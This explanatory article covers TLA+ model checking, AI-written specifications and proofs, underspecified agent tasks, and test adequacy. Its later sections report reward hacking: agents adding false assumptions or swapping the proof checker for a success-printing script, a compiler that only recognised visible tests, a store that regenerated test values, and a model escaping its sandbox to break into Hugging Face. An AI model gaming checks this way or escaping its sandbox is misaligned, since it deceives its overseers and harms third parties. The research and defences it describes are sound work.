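           /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![w] = "done"]

Next == \/ \E w \in Workers : Check(w) \/ Take(w)
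        \/ (\A w \in Workers : pc[w] = "done") /\ UNCHANGED vars

Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars /\ WF_vars(Next)

NeverNegative == stock >= 0
AllFinish == <>(\A w \in Workers : pc[w] = "done")
```

The variable `pc` holds the step that each worker will take next, and `Init` describes the starting state. `Check` and `Take` are actions, each describing one indivisible step. A primed variable stands for the value after the step, so `stock' = stock - 1` is a condition on two successive states. `Next` allows any worker to take any step open to it, so one formula covers all six orders. Its last line allows the state to stay unchanged once every worker has finished. Without that line, TLC, the most widely used model checker for TLA+, would report a deadlock.

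`Spec` combines these into a model of the system (a model in this sense has nothing to do with a language model). `NeverNegative` is an invariant, a condition that should hold in every state the system can reach. With two workers there are only ten such states. TLC explores them outwards from the start and returns a shortest path to a violation:

| State | Step taken | stock | Worker A | Worker B |
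|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | 1 | check | check |
| 2 | Check(A) | 1 | take | check |
| 3 | Check(B) | 1 | take | take |
| 4 | Take(A) | 0 | done | take |
| 5 | Take(B) | -1 | done | done |

The repair is to merge the two actions into one:

```tla
Sell(w) == /\ pc[w] = "check"
           /\ stock' = IF stock >= 1 THEN stock - 1 ELSE stock
           /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![w] = "done"]
```

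The invariant now holds. But the merged action matches the real code only if that code checks and subtracts in one indivisible step, for instance inside a database transaction, and TLC cannot verify that it does.

Choosing how finely to divide the steps is a large part of the skill. On many machines, even `stock = stock - 1` is a read followed by a write. If both workers read 1 and then both write 0, two customers have bought the same item, but the invariant `NeverNegative` still holds because stock is 0. To catch this fault, the developer would have to split `Take` into two steps, add a variable that counts sales, and require that sales plus stock always equal 1.

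### Safety, liveness and fairness

`NeverNegative` is a safety property, the kind that Schneider's monitor can enforce, so the five-state trace is enough to prove a violation. A shop that never sells anything also satisfies it, so specifications also need liveness properties, which require something to happen eventually. `AllFinish` is one; the symbol `<>` means "at some point". A counterexample to a liveness property must be infinite, and a model checker presents it as a trace that ends in a loop or in a state the system never leaves.

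Liveness needs an assumption about scheduling. The formula `[][Next]_vars` permits steps in which nothing changes, so it alone would let both workers do nothing forever, and even a correct design would fail `AllFinish`. Adding the weak fairness condition `WF_vars(Next)` rules this out by requiring that if a step that changes something stays possible, such a step eventually occurs.

That is enough here because each worker takes at most two steps. If a third worker kept restocking and emptying the shelf forever, its steps alone would satisfy the condition, and A might never move. The developer would then need a separate fairness condition for each worker. A step that is possible only now and then, such as taking a lock that others keep grabbing, needs strong fairness. This requires the step to occur if it becomes possible again and again. These conditions are assumptions about the real scheduler,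 and a liveness result isn't guaranteed if the scheduler violates them.

### What checking costs, and three tools

N processes with k local states each can have up to k^N joint states. With ten local states each, five processes have up to 100,000 joint states and ten have up to 10 billion. Checking a million states a second, it would take a tenth of a second to cover all the states for five processes, almost three hours for ten, and about 32 years for fifteen. This growth is called state explosion. Shared variables and messages in transit add to it, though many combinations are usually unreachable.

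Exploring states still takes far less computation than exploring orders, because orders that lead to the same state merge. Five workers with two steps each can act in 113,400 orders, but they have only 243 combinations of positions, each with a few possible values of stock. But real models get large. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that writes TLA+ from existing code. For one module of CometBFT, a blockchain consensus engine, TLC generated 1.9 billion states, of which 393 million were distinct.

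TLC therefore works on finite instances, such as two or three workers, and misses faults that appear only in larger ones. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MongoDB, a widely used database. Its TLA+ specification wrongly let one transaction use two routers with different read timestamps. The model-checking configuration had only one router, so the checker missed the error, and an AI agent found it later.

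Apalache is a symbolic model checker that translates the specification into formulas for an SMT solver. The solver can handle many values at once, so stock could start at any integer instead of 1. In its usual mode, Apalache explores only a bounded number of steps.

TLAPS, the TLA+ proof system, has neither limit, but someone has to supply a proof. Like a proof about a loop, this proof needs an invariant that every step preserves, called an inductive invariant.

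Suppose a lock prevents a worker from checking while another is at "take". `NeverNegative` is then true but not inductive, because it holds in a state with stock 0 and a worker at "take", and that worker's next step breaks it. The system can't reach that state, but the proof has to rule it out, so the invariant must also require that at most one worker is at "take" and that stock is at least 1 whenever a worker is there. Apalache can check whether a candidate invariant is inductive on a finite instance, and TLAPS can then prove it for any number of workers.

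### The gap between model and code

All three tools examine the model. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues write in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) that engineers usually ask how they can tell that the code implements the verified design, and that the answer is "we do not know".

Trace validation narrows the gap between the model and the code. Developers add logging so that each run records its steps, and TLC checks whether the model allows the same sequence. If the shop's code lacked the transaction, a log in which both workers check before either subtracts would contradict the merged `Sell` action, which does both in one step. TLC would catch the error only if a logged run contained that order. Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, applied the method to several distributed programs and found discrepancies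 in every one.

A model that allows behaviour the real system doesn't can easily pass trace validation. When the Specula agent modelled the replication code of the database Kudu, it made a trace fit by letting a server overwrite the end of its log unconditionally. Model checking then showed that this change let a delayed message delete a committed entry. Cheng and colleagues therefore run both checks and repair the model until it accepts the recorded traces and satisfies the invariants.

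Model-based testing turns a path through the model into a test of the code. Specula does this with each violation it finds, adding delays to force events into the required order. One such test reproduced a deadlock that had been in libgomp, the part of the GCC compiler that coordinates threads, for at least five years. If nobody can reproduce a violation, the model may be wrong.

A detailed specification refines an abstract one if, once its variables are mapped to the abstract one's, the abstract one allows all of its behaviours. Newcombe and colleagues describe a "ladder of abstraction" with correctness properties at the top, designs in the middle and executable code at the bottom. A proof in TLA+ can connect the levels above the code. Extending the proof to the code requires a programming language with a verifier, which usually means writing the system with the proof in mind from the start.

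### What Amazon reported

Newcombe and colleagues report that Amazon's engineers had used TLA+ on ten large systems by 2015. The best-known case is DynamoDB, a database that replicates customers' data across data centres. One engineer learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks, then ran the model checker TLC on a cluster of ten machines. TLC found a fault that could lose data, and the shortest trace leading to it had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing with injected failures had not found the fault.

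In another case, a team had designed and reviewed a fix for a known bug, but TLC showed that the bug could still occur through a different sequence of events. Two engineers separately specified the same algorithm in quite different styles and found the same critical fault. But a specification of a lock-free data structure failed to reveal a liveness bug because nobody had checked liveness.

These reports come from people who had championed or adopted the method, and nobody measured what the same weeks of extra testing would have found. They are good evidence that TLA+ can find serious design faults that careful engineers miss, but weaker evidence about its return on investment. According to the 2015 article, engineers at every level got useful results after two to three weeks. But in 2025, Desai and Brooker, who also co-wrote the 2015 article, reported in *Systems Correctness Practices at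 AWS* that many engineers had struggled with TLA+ once its use spread beyond the first teams. The early users were mostly volunteers or had a pressing problem, which probably explains the difference.

Amazon turned to P, a language in which developers describe a design as state machines that send one another messages. The team behind the S3 storage service used it to check the move to strong consistency, under which a read always returns the latest write. In 2023 Amazon built PObserve, which compares the logs of running systems, including those in production, with the P specification, so engineers can find where a recorded run departed from the design.

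Brooker and Desai also report that modelling a commit protocol for the Aurora database in P and TLA+ revealed a way to speed it up, from 2 network round trips to 1.5, without giving up any safety property.

The method did not cover some failures. If a server slows down briefly, clients may time out and retry, and the added load can keep the service unusable long after the original cause is gone. The 2015 article described this problem as beyond the tools then in use. By 2025 the company was simulating such behaviour because it doesn't fit neatly into safety or liveness properties.

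### AI-written TLA+ from prose

Writing the specification takes the most effort, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it. In Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues' *TLA+-Bench* (2026), a language model has to write a TLA+ module from an English description of a system. The module must first parse. TLC then checks it using a configuration file prepared for the original, human-written specification. This file sets the constants and lists the properties to check. On 100 specifications, Claude Opus 4.5's output parsed 87% of the time and passed TLC 16% of the time. GPT-5's output parsed 89% of the time but passed TLC only 4% of the time. None of three open-weight models passed TLC more than 1% of the time.

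Much of this drop comes from mismatched names. The language models were not given the configuration file, so a reasonable module could fail because its main formula was named `Spec` where the file used `HC`. Such mismatches made up 64% of the three leading models' failures. With the names supplied, Opus 4.5's score rose from 16% to 26%, and the higher figure is the better estimate of its modelling skill.

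A pass can also mean very little, because the configuration only names an invariant and the language model defines it in its own module. The leading models passed on 30 of 300 attempts. In nine of those passes, the system never left its starting state, and in another nine, the only check was that variables had the right type. That leaves 12 substantive passes, or 4% of attempts.

The paper's lowest figure, 1.7%, deserves little weight. Bisharat and colleagues got it by replacing each checked invariant with `TRUE`, running TLC again and counting the original pass as meaningful only if the new run failed. But a run that already passes should still pass when a check is removed, unless the module also uses the invariant's definition elsewhere.

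*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark from the same group, tested 25 open-weight models with four kinds of prompt. At best, 26.6% of outputs parsed and 8.6% passed TLC, both averaged over many small and old models. Three of the four kinds of prompt scored zero on TLC, but the paper attributes this to missing modules and conflicts between TLC's working directories, so those scores don't measure whether the specifications were correct.

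The leading models in both studies date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Neither study let the language model run TLC and correct its mistakes, as agents now do.

### AI-written TLA+ from code

A specification of a running system can be tested against the system's behaviour, whereas one written from prose can be compared only with the prose or with a reference specification. In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the source code of eleven systems and scored the resulting specifications in four stages. These stages check whether the specification parses, whether TLC runs its actions without errors, whether the actions match traces recorded from the real code, and whether the specification satisfies invariants written by people.

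Claude Sonnet 4 got full marks on a spinlock, a simple lock of 213 lines. For Etcd's implementation of Raft, a protocol by which servers agree on a shared log, it wrote a specification that parsed but matched under 8% of the code's actions. Three other language models, given the same plain prompt, wrote specifications that didn't parse. Across the benchmark, the specifications violated 41.9% of liveness properties and 8.3% of safety properties, partly because of missing or wrong fairness assumptions.

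*Review SysMoBench*, a practitioner's blog post, points out an odd feature of the design. The language model must satisfy invariants it has never seen, whereas the reviewer develops the invariants and the state machine together. This makes sense as a blind test of whether the language model understood the system, but if the code has a bug, a faithful TLA+ model of it should fail. The tasks also list which actions to include and which details to omit, so people have already made some of the hardest choices.

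In 2026 the same team reran the benchmark on eleven newer language models for *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA*, an article published by SIGOPS, a professional society for operating-systems researchers. The article describes specifications that reproduce a textbook protocol instead of the code. In ZooKeeper, a coordination service, a server that receives a new vote from a peer overwrites the old one. Claude Sonnet's specification added the new vote to a set and kept both, as many textbook models do. The modelled system could therefore count votes that the real one discards.

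Agents that can run the tools do much better. Specula, from many of the same researchers, collects traces, checks them, runs TLC and revises the model in a loop. Cheng and colleagues compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, on five other systems, using Claude Opus 4.8 for both.

| Source and setting | Parses | Runs | Matches the code | Satisfies invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, Sonnet 4 on the spinlock | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
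| Cheng and colleagues, Sonnet 4 on Etcd Raft | 100% | 25% | 8% | 69% |
| SIGOPS, eleven language models, eleven systems | near 100% | 30% to 92% | about 46% on average | about 41% on average |
| Cheng and colleagues, Claude Code on five systems | 100% | 79% | 70% | 84% |
| Cheng and colleagues, Specula on the same five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The rows use different systems, and the rerun changed how it scored conformance, so the table gives only a rough picture of progress. Specula's perfect scores also call for some caution because its loop keeps repairing a model until it passes trace validation and model checking, which are what SysMoBench measures. Giving Claude Code the official TLA+ skills and tools raised its overall score only from 81% to 82%, so its weakness was the lack of feedback from the running system.

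The bugs are stronger evidence, because outside developers judged some of them. Specula found 249 bugs across 48 open-source systems, 200 through model checking and the rest through reading and modelling the code. The team reported 89, and developers had confirmed 68 when the paper appeared. On the five comparison systems, Specula found 62 bugs, while plain Claude Code found two and the version with TLA+ tools found three. The median complete check took 3.7 hours and the median token cost was $57, whereas the same researchers had earlier spent months on a single specification. The result depends heavily on the language model: Specula found 10 of the 62 bugs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

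Specula also writes its own invariants, and it can get them wrong by relying on textbook knowledge. Under standard Raft, a committed entry must be in durable storage on a majority of servers. MongoDB deliberately allows a weaker setting, in which a majority only needs to hold the entry in memory, so the standard invariant would be too strict. Specula found the relevant change in MongoDB's revision history and adjusted the invariant.

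The opposite mistake is harder to detect. Specula cited code and comments as evidence for 87% of its invariants, and an invariant inferred from faulty code may describe the fault. Specula reduces this risk by also drawing on bug reports, tests and documentation, but Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss properties the system should have. Under 1% of its invariants were liveness properties, and Specula mostly relies on TLC's deadlock detection to catch systems that stop making progress.

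### Proofs about TLA+ models

Model checking covers only the instance it runs on. Cheng and colleagues' TLAPS-Bench tests whether agents can overcome that limit by proving properties of existing specifications in TLAPS. The best language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of 70 properties in at least one of three attempts, and GPT-6 Astra proved 30. Both proved all 15 properties, including liveness, of FLASH, a protocol that keeps processors' caches consistent.

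One of the Etcd Raft properties is that no two servers lead in the same term. The accepted proof strengthens this property by adding that every leader has votes from a majority and that no server votes for two candidates in one term. Any two majorities share a server, so electing two leaders in the same term would require some server to vote for both. Sol proved this property but did not prove that committed entries survive, which requires stronger invariants about the servers' logs.

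Most failed attempts ended with such an invariant missing or with lemmas that did not lead to a proof of the target property. In 537 others, the agent handed the entire property to the automatic provers without breaking it up. *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (2025) had already warned that this often fails on complex claims, and proposed having a language model split each claim into smaller ones. Finding the right abstraction mattered more than effort. On ZooKeeper's implementation, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote about 13,000 lines of intermediate proof and failed. Astra proved both leadership properties by treating recorded votes and in-transit acknowledgements alike, as claims of support for a leader.

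Some agents tried to cheat. One added a false assumption to the specification, from which anything can be proved, and another replaced the proof checker with a script that printed a success message. The benchmark now keeps the specification read-only, rejects new assumptions and grades each proof in a fresh environment with its own copy of the checker.

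## Experiments with written prompts and tests

Most coding agents work from a written request and whatever tests the project has, without a TLA+ model or a theorem. The request "Remove duplicates" leaves one obvious question unanswered, and real requests often leave several.

For *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 12 little-known open-source Python projects. Many of the descriptions that developers had attached to their changes were too vague to test a solution against, and some were empty, so the researchers had a language model rewrite every task to spell out the expected behaviour. Developers had written the original descriptions for colleagues who knew the code, so they don't show how vague prompts to agents usually are, though a developer could paste the same description into a prompt.

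### Removing requirements on purpose

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of such gaps using 48 tasks with checkable results, such as setting directory permissions or reporting on an access log. Each task has seven versions. One states everything, and each of the other six blurs or removes one kind of information: the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not touch). In a file-counting task, the full version asks for an exact line count. The version with a blurred goal asks for a suitable summary, and the version with no goal names the file without saying what to produce.

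Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, the programs that feed a model its context and carry out its tool calls. There were 20,160 runs of at most five minutes each. All seven versions were graded with the same checks, which were based on the full version. The tokens in the table are the fragments of text by which model makers usually charge.

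| Version of the task | Completed | Kept the constraints | Both | Tokens per run | Both, if someone had answered the agents' questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107,000 | – |
| Goal blurred | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 127,000 | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120,000 | 36.6% |
| Context blurred | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,000 | 34.4% |
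| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 | 29.1% |
| Constraints blurred | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 126,000 | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,000 | 3.2% |

An unclear goal mostly kept agents from finishing. Unclear context increased token use the most, by about 67,000 tokens per run, probably because agents searched through possible sources. Even with the extra tokens, they finished far fewer tasks.

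When the constraints were left out, agents completed slightly more tasks than with the full request, but every completed run broke a rule. The test design partly explains this, because the tasks include tools that reach protected data or otherwise break the rules, and an agent can't knowingly obey a rule that nobody has told it. Someone who checked only the finished work would have rated these runs as highly as the ones with complete instructions.

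Success on complete instructions also did not reliably predict success on incomplete ones. Of the five models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the two highest success rates on the full versions but the two lowest average success rates on the other six versions.

### Asking and guessing

Across the six incomplete versions, agents mostly guessed rather than asking. They asked a question in about 9% to 11% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 27% in the fourth, NullClaw. All four harnesses used the same models, so a team may be able to change how often its agent asks by changing the software around the model.

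Nobody answered these questions, so an agent that stopped to ask for a missing goal counted as a failure. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the full version. This raises the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, but only to 3.2% when the constraints are missing, because agents seldom ask about a prohibition they have no reason to suspect.

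The estimate assumes a user who supplies everything that was missing. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of 700 underspecified software tasks, points out that a question is useful only if the answer makes success more likely and the person who reported the problem knows it. In *LHAW* (2026), another experiment that deliberately removed information, agents could question a simulated user and carry on with the answer. But the simulated user could see the original, complete prompt, so it was better informed than many real users.

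A clarifying question can also take the form of a test. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri describes, shows the user an input, such as [1,2,3,2,4], for which candidate programs give different outputs. The user then says whether a proposed output is right. In a small study, TiCoder helped developers judge AI-written code.

Some gaps in a specification become apparent only once a program exists. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, had an agent write a database with a memory budget of 8 GB. The first workable version used all 8 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the evaluation. The researchers had assumed that any reasonable design would leave some memory free. After they added a field for headroom to the specification, the same agent left about 15% free.

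### Instruction files and longer specifications

Many teams try to supply information missing from their prompts by writing it once in a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of every task. Makers of coding agents recommend these files, and more than 60,000 public GitHub repositories contain one.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether context files help coding agents. They ran four agents, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, on 138 tasks of their own and 300 from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues in which an agent must change an existing codebase so that certain tests pass. Files that the agents generated lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on SWE-bench and 2 points on the new tasks, while files written by the projects' developers raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant.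 The generated files increased costs by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on the new tasks. With the developers' files, the average cost of a task in Claude Code rose from $1.15 to $1.30.

The agents did follow the instructions in the files. They ran uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which accounts for much of the extra cost. But overviews of the repository, which agent makers often recommend, didn't help agents find the relevant files any sooner.

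Two features of the design limit what can be concluded from the result. The experiment measured success with tests, which rarely check whether code follows a project's conventions, and those conventions are much of what such files contain. The 138 new tasks also had rewritten descriptions that already contained the information the agent needed, so there were few missing requirements for the files to add.

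*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), a smaller study with two agents and three Python repositories, also detected no gain in correctness, though it could rule out only gains larger than about 10 to 15 points. Supplying the context selectively reduced wasted runs of the full test suite, so a file may save some time even if it doesn't improve correctness.

There is less evidence on structured requirements for a single task, such as the documents Spec Kit organises. In *Why AI Coding Agents Still Need Clear Specs*, Eisele argues that total effort is lowest when a specification has about as much detail as clear acceptance criteria, because vaguer ones lead to rework and repeated review, while a 40-page document takes too long to write and check. This is plausible, but Eisele gives no measurements.

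Huang and colleagues' experiment comes closest to measuring the benefit of a requirements document, because its full versions contain the sort of information that such a document would hold. In that experiment, stating the goal raised success from 12.5% to 76.5%, whereas general advice about a repository changed it by a couple of points in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests. So the content of a document probably matters far more than having one. The comparison overstates the benefit of requirements documents, though, since researchers who delete a requirement know exactly what to put back, while a developer writing a document has to work out what is missing.

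### How much passing the tests proves

Researchers can find out how weak a test suite is by adding tests and seeing which accepted solutions now fail. HumanEval+ did this in 2023 for HumanEval, the source of the duplicates task, using about 80 times as many tests. Models' scores fell because the few original tests per problem had let wrong programs through.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that audits of SWE-bench found tests that rejected correct patches and tests that accepted wrong ones. Screeners removed tasks with vague descriptions or over-strict tests to produce a cleaner subset, SWE-bench Verified, but the remaining tests were still weak. In that subset, 7.8% of the patches counted as correct failed the developers' own tests, which is possible because the benchmark runs only part of each project's test suite. The share of wrong patches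 may well be higher, since the developers' tests don't cover every case either.

Newer benchmarks have the same problem. Gloaguen and colleagues had a language model write the tests for most of their 138 tasks, then reviewed those tests by hand. On average, the tests run 75% of the code that the original developers changed, but for one task they run only 2.5%. A test can also run a line without checking its result.

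Tests can also omit requirements that a maintainer would take for granted. Liu and colleagues' agents produced databases that passed every test but that a careful maintainer would reject. The researchers compared the designs with what a production system needs. None reclaimed space from old data, because the 30-second benchmark never filled the available storage. Several would shut down on reaching a fixed limit, and one silently dropped writes in a rare case.

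### Agents that satisfy the tests and not the task

Gaps in a test suite matter more when an agent can run the tests, read the failures and try again hundreds of times. The agent is then searching for any program that passes, and a shortcut may be easier to find than a correct program. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

ImpossibleBench exposes cheating by altering coding tasks so that no honest solution can pass the tests. *Truthgate* (2026), a later study that reuses some of the tasks, reports that leading models often pass anyway. They pass by changing the tests or by writing code that treats the tested inputs as special cases.

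How often agents cheat depends heavily on the set-up. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved test cheat in a repository and ran Claude Code there 200 times. No run copied or removed the cheat. By the same arithmetic as for random tests, the copying rate in that repository is unlikely to be above about 1.5%. Mawer was responding to a Harvard preprint in which 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Mawer attributes the difference to the rules for accepting work rather than to bad examples in the code.

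Impossible tasks and planted cheats are artificial. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large but ordinary programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. Each came with a written specification and visible tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests then combined the same features. For an SQL database, the visible tests check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. The researchers measured the gap

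Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had gaps of 43 to 48 points, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. The worst gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size was only a loose predictor.

In the most extreme case, Codex wrote a 2,900-line C compiler that compiled nothing. Like the program that always returns [1,3,4], it produced stored answers, in this case by recognising the visible test programs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure selected the fake because it scored higher on the visible tests.

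Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad. Tests that combine features are harder, so a flawed program written without cheating would show a gap too. When the researchers inspected the programs, deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, the agent had written features that worked separately but failed together. The user gets a broken program in both cases, but forbidding cheating would not fix bad design.

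### The database that stopped storing its data

Liu and colleagues' project also produced a widely retold example of reward hacking. Their agents were writing key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. After about twelve rounds without progress, one version ran about six times faster, and a surprised reviewer read the code.

The benchmark calculated its test values from the key and a small seed. The program had stopped saving the values and instead kept a 16-byte seed for each key, from which it recalculated the value on each read. Every read returned the right bytes, so the tests passed, and the whole workload now fitted in memory. The researchers had chosen key-value stores partly because "a read returns the last value written" seemed too simple a rule for an agent to get around.

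Krentsel and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the database, identify two faults. The requirements didn't state that the store must keep arbitrary values, and the benchmark used predictable values. Lorica (2026) repeats this diagnosis in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*.

The second fault seems more important. An example specification in Liu and colleagues' paper already requires a read to return the last value written. A store that can return only values from the benchmark's formula breaks that rule for almost any other data. The written rule was good enough, but the tests missed the violation because of how their inputs were chosen, and more tests from the same generator would have missed it too.

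### Whether better or hidden tests help

The natural response is to write better tests. For the database, Liu and colleagues recommend using values that the program cannot reconstruct, and restarting the system to check that the data is still there.

They also use an auditor, another AI agent that periodically reads the code, looks for shortcuts and writes tests to block them. In one run, on a record of real cache traffic from Meta, the programming agent used each key directly as a position in an array. That works only because the keys in this record are closely packed whole numbers. The auditor added a test that scrambled the keys, so the agent had to write a proper lookup, which reduced the program's speed by 17%. The finished program was still 1.4 times as fast as FASTER, an established key-value store. The auditor accounted for about 1% of the run's $79 cost.

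The number of checks also mattered. Another shortcut in that run corrupted about one read in 225 million. The test suite caught it, but an ordinary suite of a few hundred tests would almost certainly have missed it.

Plain Claude Code, given the same specifications and number of rounds, took shortcuts on several workloads. It lacked the planning and reviewing agents in the researchers' system as well as the auditor, so the comparison doesn't show how much the auditor itself helped.

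Zhao and colleagues got mixed results when they added visible tests that combined features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. Their explanation is that extra tests help an agent that could have written the right program but had no sign that anything was wrong. If the agent isn't able to combine the features, extra tests give it more cases to fit without showing it how to combine them.

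Lorica recommends hiding some tests from the agent so that it can't tailor the program to them. Hidden tests exposed the fake compiler immediately. But they reveal a bad program only after the agent has written it, and if the agent keeps receiving the results, it can start fitting the program to those tests too.

Hidden tests are also a crude way to identify cheating, since code with an honest mistake fails them too. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking, holds back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. Zhao and colleagues report that language models acting as judges detected cheating better than these held-out tests did. But on another benchmark that Zhao and colleagues cite, GPT-5.2 acting as a judge detected only 63% of the cheating.

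Keeping tests hidden can be difficult too. Krentsel and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident involving an OpenAI model that was taking a cybersecurity benchmark. The model exploited an unknown flaw to escape its test environment and reached the internet. It then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the benchmark's reference solutions. Krentsel and colleagues recommend blocking network access by default and checking that the block works before an evaluation begins.

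## Experiments with types, properties and runtime contracts

A test specifies the expected output for one input, so an agent can write a program that works only for the inputs it sees. Types, properties and runtime contracts set rules that cover many inputs, and developers can add them in ordinary languages such as TypeScript, Python and C++. In most experiments, an AI model infers these rules from existing code and its documentation, so the rules can repeat mistakes in the code.

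### Types

Type checkers usually examine code after it is written, but they can also guide a language model while it writes. The model produces a program one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software called the decoder picks one. In type-constrained decoding, a checker tests whether the code so far, plus the candidate token, could still be completed as a program with correct types. If it couldn't, the decoder discards the token and picks another.

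This is harder than checking a finished program. Suppose a model is writing `remove_duplicates` in TypeScript, has to return a list of numbers, and has got as far as `return numbers.length`. The length is a number, not a list, but the checker can't reject the line yet, because it could continue like this:

```typescript
return numbers.length.toString().split("").map(Number);
```

The finished line returns the digits of the list's length, which is useless but has the right type. The checker therefore has to search for the types that further calls and operators could reach. It blocks the model only from ending the statement right after `length`.

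Niels Mündler and colleagues built such a decoder for TypeScript in 2025 and tested it on two sets of short exercises, one of them HumanEval. It cut compile errors by more than half, but when the models wrote programs from scratch, the number that passed the exercises' tests rose by only a few percent. An agent that can run the compiler finds its type errors soon after making them, so the technique probably matters less for agents than for models that write a program in one go.

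Few of the remaining errors concern types. In *No Room for Bugs*, Hellerstein (2026) separates universal properties, such as memory safety, from the rules of one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". Ordinary type systems enforce universal properties. Whether a function should drop every number that appears more than once or keep one copy of it is a rule of one program, and both versions of the function have the same type.

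Even Rust's unusually strict type checker misses such mistakes. In *agentic testing*, Luu (2026) had agents write Rust code for Zstd, a compression format. The program should compute `byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00`, where `<< 8` multiplies by 256. Many agents replaced the last plus sign with `|`, which combines the bits of two numbers without carrying. The two expressions have the same type and agree whenever `byte2` is 0. If `byte1` is 0 and `byte2` is 1, the right answer is 32,768 and the agents' answer is 32,512. A refinement type requiring the result to be at least 32,512, the value of `0x7F00`, would also miss the mistake, because the wrong expression meets that requirement. A type that caught it would have to nearly repeat the formula.

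### Properties that an agent infers

Developers use property-based tests less than example tests, mostly because good properties are hard to think of. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) used an agent to come up with them. The agent is a long prompt for Claude Code, which reads a Python module, its documentation and the code that calls it, proposes properties, and turns them into Hypothesis tests. The prompt allows only properties that the code is claimed to have, and lists common patterns. For example, a filtered list is no longer than the original, and decoding an encoded value gives the value back.

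When a test fails, the agent decides whether the code or the test is wrong, and rewrites the test if the failure was a false alarm. It also rechecks tests that pass. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe a vacuous test that passed only because the agent had wrapped all of it in a block that caught every error. Once the agent removed the block, the test failed and exposed a bug.

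For `remove_duplicates`, the common patterns lead to three properties: the result is no longer than the input, it contains only numbers from the input, and running the function again changes nothing. All three hold for both readings of the task, and also for a program that returns the list unchanged. Reversing the input separates the readings. A program that keeps one copy turns [1,2,3,2,4] into [1,2,3,4] and the reversed list into [4,2,3,1], which is not the reverse of the first result. But an agent has no reason to require that reversing the input reverses the output unless it already knows which reading the user wants.

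Maaz and colleagues ran the agent, using Claude Opus 4.1, on 933 modules from 100 popular Python packages. It filed 984 bug reports. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of them and judged 28 to be valid bugs, of which 16 were worth reporting to the maintainers. The other 22 were false alarms, a rate of 44% with a margin of error of about 14 points. The false-alarm rate across all the reports was probably higher, because the sample left out the fifth that a model had scored lowest. The two reviewers also disagreed often before discussing the cases, so validity was partly a matter of judgment. Reports that got full marks under a revised scoring method were more often valid (18 of 21).

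Some of the bugs were in heavily used code. NumPy, Python's main numerical library, has a function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution. These numbers should never be negative, but rounding errors sometimes made the function return a negative one. In another package, the agent tested whether a hash function gave different outputs for different inputs. This property is too strict, since two inputs can legitimately share a hash, but testing it revealed that the function gave every list the same hash.

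The false alarms show that an agent can't always infer from code what the code is meant to do. The agent assumed that a function for the date of Easter should always return a Sunday, and found years in which it didn't. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the dates followed the older Julian calendar. In the Requests library, the agent found that a class called `LookupDict` didn't behave like a Python dictionary. The class's name and code both suggested that it should, but a maintainer had already explained in 2022 that it wasn't supposed to.

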